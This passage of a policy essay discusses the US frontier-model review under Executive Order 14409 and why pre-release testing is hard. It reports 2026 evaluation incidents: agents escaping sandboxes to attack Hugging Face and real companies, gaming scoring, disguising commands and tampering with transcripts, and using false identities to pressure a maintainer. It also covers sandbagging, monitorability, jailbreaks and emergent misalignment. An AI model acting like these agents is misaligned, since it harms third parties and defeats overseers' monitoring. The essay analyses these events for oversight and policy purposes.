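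GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. The government made a request, and nobody has reported that it threatened OpenAI. But OpenAI gave up an open launch it wanted, two weeks after the government forced its main competitor to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users. Any company would have taken that into account. OpenAI then waited for permission before expanding the release.

The Foundation for American Innovation therefore goes too far in attributing the licensing to the order itself, but the critics are right about June and July, when the government decided case by case who could use two companies' models and both companies complied. Whether this continued under the August framework is less clear. OpenAI attributed its pause before the September launch of GPT-6 Astra to its own safety rules, and the government was still clearing trusted partners for some model that month, but neither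 fact shows whether a company could have refused.

The courts have not settled the question either. An article on the legal website Just Security argued that a mandatory permit would need a basis in a statute, which the order doesn't cite, and that courts would immediately block a permit requirement that lacked one. But a court can only rule if someone sues. Anthropic negotiated with the government, and OpenAI agreed to its request. A developer that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason not to sue, even if it would probably win.

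### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. The tasks might reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and which kinds of attack worry it most. Developers could also train a model to do badly on published tasks, so that it fell below the threshold while remaining dangerous. Customer lists are sensitive too, because they are commercially valuable and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show criminals where to steal it.

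These reasons apply much less to the seven-page framework. The order already outlines it, including the 30-day limit and the use of trusted partners. A description of how to apply, how officials protect a developer's secrets and how quickly they must respond would be of little use to a hacker. The framework may contain sensitive details, but the government could remove those and publish the rest. The government says it cannot do this for any of the 60 pages, which is hard to believe of a framework it prepared for discussion with private companies.

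The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public won't learn the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or the reasons for any decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials treat similar models alike. This matters more than usual because the administration has been fighting Anthropic in court since February over the company's work for the military. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published criteria, the government can't convincingly show that it wasn't retaliating.

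Officials also told CAISI, the government's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Secrecy helps large companies as well. Smaller AI developers complained to Nolan (2026) that the government might be deciding who gets a head start. A company that knows the procedure can schedule its tests and choose its partners months before a launch, while one that doesn't may learn the requirements only when an official calls. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. The review probably burdens large developers more for now, since few small ones can train a model that would cross the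 threshold. Large developers benefit more clearly from early access, because organisations have a reason to buy from them if trusted partners are drawn from their customer lists.

### One agency as author and examiner

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. However, several agencies develop the benchmark together, and the director makes "such a determination", a phrase that could refer to the threshold, the designation of a particular model, or both. On the Federation's reading, no outside expert is responsible for catching the NSA's errors. Such errors are likely in a new field, and outsiders know about the setup error in AISI's Zero Energy range only because AISI published it.

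The NSA may also have mixed motives. It both defends networks and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is good at hacking is useful to it as well as dangerous. Three days after signing the order, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order requires rules on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, but those rules are presumably in the framework, which outsiders cannot read.

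The Federation suggests giving the assessments to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and Defense Department contracts. They don't depend on AI developers for money, which addresses Selbst's worry about private assessors. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

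This would be an improvement, but the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and they might hesitate to tell their main customer that its benchmark is bad. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days, though the Federation thinks this is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. It would also help if the centres reviewed the benchmark once in advance, so they didn't have to start over with each model.

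The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital could then see whether it qualifies and what security it needs before it can receive a covered model. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get better access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. They are also the least likely to be important customers of a frontier developer. Published criteria would remove this disadvantage without revealing anything about the benchmark.

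### A power written by Congress

Neither of the Federation's changes would affect the export controls, which the government can still use against a developer that declines to cooperate. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to pass a law allowing the president to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. These limits would apply whichever law the president used, including export control law, and would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

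Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the ban. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company would therefore accept a stronger formal power than any in the order, if it could see the evidence and respond to it.

In June, such a law would probably have required the government to describe the jailbreak in writing, and a judge could have asked whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. But a court case takes time, and a model that really did help thousands of criminals could cause serious harm in the meantime. A restriction that takes effect at once but expires unless the government justifies it would deal with both problems.

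Congress has several proposals before it. The Center describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which includes security testing of frontier models. The Service also suggests that Congress consider whether to keep the voluntary approach.

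### The comparison with environmental review

The United States now has a review of new technology, but it bears very little resemblance to NEPA, the model that Froomkin, Selbst and others wanted for such a review.

| | Review under NEPA | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The agency publishes its study | The benchmark is classified and the government withholds the framework |
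| Alternatives | The agency compares several options, including doing nothing | The order requires no comparison |
| Comment | Anyone can respond to the agency's notice | Only invited companies discussed the framework |
| Appeal | Opponents can sue over an inadequate study | The order creates no right that a court can enforce |

The missing comparison of alternatives would have been useful to other developers. For GPT-5.6, officials could have considered an open launch, a preview for partners, or a general release that limited the most advanced hacking functions to vetted users, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6 Astra. They could have explained in a page, without revealing anything secret, why they preferred the preview, which would have helped the next developer plan its release.

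Some of the differences are reasonable. Environmental statements have recently taken about two years, and no AI developer could wait that long. A comment period on each unreleased model would also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. The government could still have invited comments once on the framework, since the same rules will apply to many models. Security researchers, hospitals and smaller developers could then have pointed out problems before August.

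The two systems also differ in what they can compel. NEPA required the Forest Service to publish its study of the ski resort but could not have made the agency refuse the permit. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 within hours, though it never saw a written explanation of the government's concern.

The American review is also much narrower than its market effects might suggest. The benchmark measures whether a model can attack other systems, and the order doesn't cover robustness or privacy. A model that scores well below the NSA's threshold could still follow emailed instructions to send a hospital's patient records to an attacker.

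The government apparently banned Fable 5 because it was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards that distinguish it from Mythos 5. Even in that case, the benchmark as the order describes it couldn't show whether users could do so, because it tests the underlying model that the two share.

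## Why a system still under development is hard to review

Under Executive Order 14409, American officials may have to judge a model before almost anyone outside its developer has used it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such early judgments are difficult. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers named this problem Collingridge's dilemma.

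One of Collingridge's examples is the car. In the early 1900s a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Nobody could have predicted the later harm confidently enough to justify strict controls. Decades afterwards the harm was obvious, but by then people had built suburbs and motorways around driving.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much, so he concentrated on keeping later changes easy. He advised decision-makers to prefer options they can reverse, look for signs that they were wrong, and avoid commitments that make mistakes expensive. An electricity company, for example, might build several small power stations one at a time so that it could stop after the first if demand fell. An AI developer following this advice would prefer to offer a model through an API, which it can switch off, rather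 than publish the weights.

The dilemma probably overstates how little people know at the start. Researchers described prompt injection in 2022, before most companies had connected language models to email, and companies connected them anyway. Late change is also possible, as when governments removed lead from petrol, though only after decades of harm. A developer that holds back to stay flexible may also lose customers to one that doesn't. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) raises a different problem: people's values can change along with the technology. The study examined online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, in which people reconsidered what privacy meant to them.

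AI systems also have no single early stage of development. A developer that replaces its model several times a year gets repeated chances to fix problems, but each new model may introduce others, and customers already rely on the product.

### When the test causes the harm

Developers test models before release to find problems while they can still prevent harm. In 2026 some of the tests caused harm themselves.

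In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a flag, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but could fetch software from an internal server. Agents that were stuck used this server to leave messages for each other, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

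Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research carried out an independent investigation of the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had found a way to generate flags without solving the tasks. They expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject these flags, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check transcripts, and the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

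OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message on May 12, during training, and a team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. When the server failed in early July, the people who led the response didn't realise what the messages meant, and OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing. Agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems on July 11, and OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on July 19.

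After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

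In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used stolen login details to get further into a security company's network. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

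AISI's testers had a similar problem in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, agents took action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran.

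The OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases all arose during evaluations, although the behaviour in OpenAI's case began in training. The origin of another set of incidents is less clear. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. They found that agents had got into staging environments, which are copies of websites that engineers use for trials, and seemed to be looking for health statistics and other data, "possibly as part of an evaluation". Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI agents also posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online, which was a privacy failure whether or not it happened in a test.

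In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on testing agents that have access to tools or networks, or that run with reduced safeguards. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to:

- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- give it few permissions, and login details that expire soon and that staff can quickly revoke
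- practise the emergency shutdown, and make sure operators can isolate systems
- fix weaknesses and apply the lessons of earlier incidents

ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic relied partly on a prompt, and neither it nor Irregular knew that the prompt gave the models false information about the internet. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called for real-time oversight because detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

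Stricter containment can make a test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet. Containment also takes time to build. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most testing only around October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, which may partly explain why AISI's cyber range results for that model appeared only in December.

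### Abilities that testers miss

A model might do more under other conditions than it did in a test. ExploitGym scores agents one at a time, but on the message board, hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. A reviewer who tested only single agents would have underestimated what many copies of the model could do together.

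The scores could also make a model look better than it was. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how an agent obtained a flag, so an agent could pass without exploiting the flaw the task was about.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, AISI had found by December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but it had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. That month AISI also published an exercise evaluating ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The lack of evidence for spontaneous sandbagging offers limited reassurance now, because the finding is a year old and covers weaker models than those on sale today.

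Some abilities go untested because nobody thinks of them. Ee and colleagues noted in 2023 that general-purpose models have so many possible uses that developers can't identify all the risks. Before July 2026, few testers would have thought to check whether agents could use a software server as a message board.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, its results will make it look safer than it is. In Anthropic's incidents, by contrast, models mistook real targets for part of a test.

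Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and continued the attack. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models respond better, but cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish a trend.

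Good and bad test results are both hard to interpret. A model that attacks a company may have classified it as fictional, while a model that refuses may have detected that it was being tested. Making scenarios more realistic only partly solves this problem, because hacking tests already contain so many realistic details that a model can't use them to tell a real target from a simulated one.

Testers can look for an explanation in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring this reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had not been running its monitors on those tests.

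The records may be unreliable, however. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The tampering was meant to fool the scoring program, but a human reviewer would have read the same altered records.

AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release tests to track the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), which draws on 25 expert interviews, explains that developers also need this kind of oversight beyond the first review,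 to monitor models in use and investigate incidents.

### Changes after the review

A reviewer examines one combination of model, tools and instructions, but customers may soon be using a different one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software. A company that connects the same model to its own software can't assume it will get the same protection.

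An agent's harness is the software that connects its model to its tools. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD, which has published guidance on how the harness affects an agent's security, considers prompt injection impossible to fix and recommends controls in the harness instead. Much of a system's protection may therefore lie in the part that customers can change most easily. If the hospital that limited its assistant to one patient's record later let it search the appointment system, the earlier test results would no longer apply.

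A customer can also change the model itself through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. A security review of the original model would not have revealed this behavior.

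### Use inside the developer, and release for good

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers, so a review timed for release would not have covered it. The 30-day window in the American review would not have helped either, because it applies before a developer gives a model to trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that officials finished the review framework weeks after the break-ins.

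Agents that a developer uses internally may also be able to reach systems that no customer can. OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters in July. In a May 2026 report on internal agents, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models for that study, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

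Publishing a model's weights creates the opposite problem, because the developer can no longer recall the model or control how people change it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company did not rate as high-risk in either field. This is a better test for an open-weight model than checking whether the original refuses harmful requests. But OpenAI could try only the methods it knew in 2025, and people with the weights can apply better ones as they appear.

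### What a clean test can show

Even when a test is realistic and nothing changes afterwards, a clean result leaves room for many failures. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use and testers run *n* independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, statisticians set this probability to 5%:

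(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
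|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

AISI's July test shows that a short clean record proves little. Agents running Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. Agents running five of the seven models tested took none, but those five models had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. For nine clean runs, the exact upper bound on the rate of unsanctioned action is 28%, so the test can't show that any of the five was safer than Mythos 5.

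Anthropic's search shows how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. The three break-ins involved 6 of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of those six.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same task, and in AISI's test some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A reviewer learns less from 300 similar trials than from 300 different ones, so the real upper bound is higher than 1%.

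The bound on the failure rate is even more misleading when someone is attacking the system, because it holds only if future uses resemble the trials. Suppose emails come in 1,000 equally common kinds, and an assistant always fails on one of them. The average failure rate is 0.1%, and a test with 300 random emails has a 74% chance of finding no failures. Ordinary users will rarely see the failure, but an attacker who finds the bad kind will send only emails of that kind and succeed every time.

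Attackers can often find such a weakness if they keep looking. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is a large improvement, but several hours is still little work for a criminal who can reuse the method thousands of times.

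### Reviewing more than once

Since no single review can settle whether a system is safe, most proposed remedies spread review over the system's life, as in the lifecycle approach that Ee and colleagues described. OpenAI has moved in this direction since July and now monitors the chain of thought in all training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

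Reviews at several stages address the risks of a developer using its own system internally, which a review at release can't. These reviews still depend on people acting on what they see, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in May, and on monitors that may become less effective as models change.

A limited release is closest to what Collingridge recommended. Vetted partners try things that testers didn't think of, and the developer can still switch the model off. If they use it 300,000 times without a failure, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate falls to ten in a million uses. But these partners have little reason to attack the model, so their use of it is weak evidence of what criminals could make it do.

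A new assessment can cover tools, permissions and fine-tuning added after the first review, but someone has to decide which changes require one. US agencies decide for themselves whether new information requires them to supplement an environmental impact statement. A clearer rule for AI would require a new assessment whenever the weights change or the system can access new data or take a new kind of action. Developers would probably object to the cost, although a small change might need only a few tests. The rule would be almost impossible to enforce against someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home.

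Continuously updated documentation would help a reviewer notice such changes. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) criticises model cards, which report how a model performed at one point in time. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined several models and safety filters with feedback from users, so a separate card for each part would not have explained how the whole system behaved. The paper also finds the reverse problem in Canada's impact assessment form, which asks about a system's effects but little about the design choices that could cause them.

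Mehta and colleagues prefer "Reward Reports", in which designers state what they expect a system to do, record each change, and keep comparing results with those expectations. They would add standard performance measures and feedback from users. A Reward Report for the hospital's assistant might show that wrong replies became more common in the week after the supplier changed the model. Such a report helps only with problems that someone notices and records honestly, and it can't reveal an ability nobody has tested.

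A safety case is a developer's written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long required safety cases. They could help when tests are incomplete, because the developer has to state its assumptions. A safety case for Anthropic's tests would have included the claim that the models couldn't reach the internet, and a reviewer could have asked who had checked this.

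A developer can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. After a British military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case also can't cover a danger that its writers haven't imagined.

Incident reporting helps with those dangers because other developers can check for a problem once someone has described it. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it disclosed in October as critical, and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. California's 15-day deadline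 starts when an incident is discovered, so it doesn't address slow detection. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

METR also wants independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Hugging Face investigation shows that these are possible, since OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts with Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment. It also shows how much such investigations depend on the company's cooperation. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Their assignment excluded the earlier incidents in training, where the behaviour had started.

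The power to withdraw a model limits the damage when every earlier check has failed. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's letter. A hospital could have managed without an assistant for the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable if it had kept enough trained staff, but it would have struggled if it had dismissed them, which illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Withdrawal also doesn't stop people from using copies of the weights that they have stolen or downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to find the serious problems before release, without a limited trial that it can end.
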